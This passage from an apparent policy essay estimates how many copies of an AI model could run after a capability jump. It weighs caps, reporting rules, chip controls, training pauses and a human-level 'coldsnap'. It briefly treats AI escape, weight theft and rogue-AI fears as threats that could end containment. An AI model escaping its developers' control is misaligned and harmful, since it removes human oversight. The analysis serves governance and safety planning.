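A cap would directly limit the number of copies. If a laboratory could use only 1 percent of its chips for a new model at first and could double that share every two weeks, it would need about 13 weeks to reach 100 percent. In the example of the cheap model, it would start with 70,000 copies instead of 3.5 million. But a method that made the model ten times as efficient would let the laboratory run 700,000 copies on the same chips without breaking the rule, so the cap should limit copies or output instead of chips. A laboratory that adopted a cap when its competitors had not would also risk losing customers to them.

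Weekly reports would let a government learn of a jump after three or four days on average, compared with about six weeks for quarterly reports. The government would still need the legal power to respond.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. Identity checks could make it harder for a thief to rent 10,000 chips, but the reports would have covered only training, so they would not have shown how many copies of a model a customer was running. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require both the companies that develop models and the companies that host them to secure their systems. Checks on customers can be hard to introduce at short notice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned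 the model off for everyone because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign.

Chips themselves could do some of the checking. Members of Congress proposed in 2025 that exported AI chips should report their location, though a chip's location does not show how many copies it runs. Researchers have also suggested chips that stop working unless their owner regularly renews a license. A new design covers only chips made afterward. If the stock doubles each year, half of it would still lack the new controls after one year and a quarter after two.

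An agreement between the United States and China could cover about 82 percent of the computing power added since 2022, going by Epoch AI's figures for where chips have ended up. The two countries have agreed to much less. In September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. One government could use the channel to warn the other that a model had escaped or that someone had stolen its weights. A warning could save days of confusion, but the channel does not limit how many copies can run in either country.

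The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an agreement under which countries would put their AI chips in monitored facilities. The agreement would cover existing chips, but inspectors would first have to find them. Governments usually take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, so this one would help in the first weeks after a jump in AI capabilities only if they had already signed it.

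### Why rules about training can miss a jump

Several laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Ord lists the European Union's AI Act, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California's law, which combines computation and revenue thresholds. A Biden administration order, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. These thresholds made sense while the largest training runs produced the most capable models.

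A better way to run an existing model adds nothing to the computation that went into training it. The number of copies could therefore rise tenfold without the model crossing any new threshold. A distilled model might fall below the threshold altogether. One that uses 20 billion weights for each token and learns from 5 trillion tokens takes:

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²³ operations

This is about a seventeenth of the European threshold. If a larger model that uses 200 billion weights per token wrote all the training text, that would add 2 × 10²⁴ operations and bring the total to about a quarter of the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone notices it.

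Thresholds would still cover many of the large models that developers distill into smaller ones, and developers usually train the large models first. Safety work tied to training can catch problems at that stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This could give people more time to respond to a new model, but it would not help if the number of copies of a finished model rose suddenly.

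### What happens to the chips during a training pause

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its security and monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had moved resources toward safety.

If a company pauses only its training, it can use the freed chips to run more copies. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, training runs and the generation of training data take up 57 percent of a company's chips, and its AI researchers use 6 percent. If the company gave all the freed chips to the AI researchers, their share would rise to 63 percent and their number from 300,000 to about 3.2 million. They could not train the next large model during the pause, but they could look for ways to run the current one with less computing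 power, which would allow still more copies.

New chips would also keep arriving. A laboratory whose supply grows fourfold a year has twice as many chips after six months. If it ran models on half of its chips before the pause and on all of them afterward, it could run four times as many copies after six months.

OpenAI's actions that summer went beyond training. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it also stopped copies in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with access to the internet, and let them resume only under stricter controls. Pausing reinforcement learning also stops the copies that do practice tasks for it. But the company had many other uses for its chips. By September 11, demand for Astra had left it so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises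 it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

At a staff meeting, Altman had also raised the idea of a joint pause with other laboratories, though Siddiqui noted that competitors might find it hard to agree. If they agreed to stop only training, each would have good reason to use the freed chips to win customers. A pause meant to limit the number of copies would therefore have to restrict inference too.

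### If ability stopped near human level

The two forum writers who estimated the number of copies by five methods also described a much longer break in progress, an "AI coldsnap", in which AI would reach roughly human level and stay there for several years. The effect on society would then depend mainly on how many copies could run. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would increase the country's full-time workforce of 135 million by about three quarters.

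They suggested several possible causes. Researchers might reach a technical plateau, governments might pause development, or companies might stop because of their own safety commitments. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, or the next training run might take a long time. They thought a government pause was especially likely at this point, because politicians who had ignored weaker systems would recognize a human-level system as dangerous.

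Of these causes, only a collapse in chip production would stop the number of chips from growing. If the world then had 35 million H100e and each copy needed one, it could run at most 35 million copies, and fewer as chips wore out. In the other cases factories could keep working, and the number of copies might double each year. Better algorithms could also raise the number. If they kept cutting the computing power needed to run a model to a third each year, the same chips could run nine times as many copies after two years. The number of copies would stay fixed for years only if chip production and algorithmic progress both stopped.

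Even if the number of AI copies kept growing, people would have more time to respond than if the AI's ability kept rising too. Safety researchers could study one kind of system for years, and governments could write rules for it without guessing what the next model would do.

### Whether a short containment would change anything

Byrnes doubts that the period before AI spreads to most of the world's chips matters much. He expects theft, escape, competitors or the company's own bidding for chips to end it. The causes of a coldsnap would not reliably prevent that spread. A war over Taiwan, for example, would not stop anyone from running a stolen model on existing chips.

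Byrnes thinks the important question is whether anyone does something during this period that changes what happens afterward. He expects the company to run benchmarks, do research, make money and meet with officials, but not to make the world able to withstand other people's uncontrolled AI, even if the company has millions of copies that do what it wants.

One of the forum writers replied that an AI barely at human level would be less likely to escape. A government pause could also halt work at all the leading companies, not only the first to build such an AI, and its arrival might persuade other developers to take the risks more seriously. These are reasons to expect containment to last longer, but they don't show that people would use the extra time well.

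Software security is a better example. Suppose a laboratory used 1 percent of 7 million H100e to find and fix software flaws for nine weeks, the time between the Mythos preview and the release of Fable 5. If each H100e did 3 to 27 workdays of work a day, as in the estimate based on gotree, together they would do 13 to 119 million workdays of work. Even the lower figure is about what 50,000 programmers do in a year.

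Many of those repairs would remain useful even after every competitor had a similar model, because an attacker cannot use a flaw that has been fixed. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it calls the present a "defender's window". The repairs would do less for organizations that take years to update their software, and would not protect anyone from a biological weapon. Byrnes' doubt therefore applies most to dangers that need a permanent defense everywhere, and less to those that a few large software companies could reduce within weeks.

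If competitors were as close as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026, such a period might last only weeks or a few months. To use it, a government would have to decide, before the model existed, which software to repair first and who could approve the changes.
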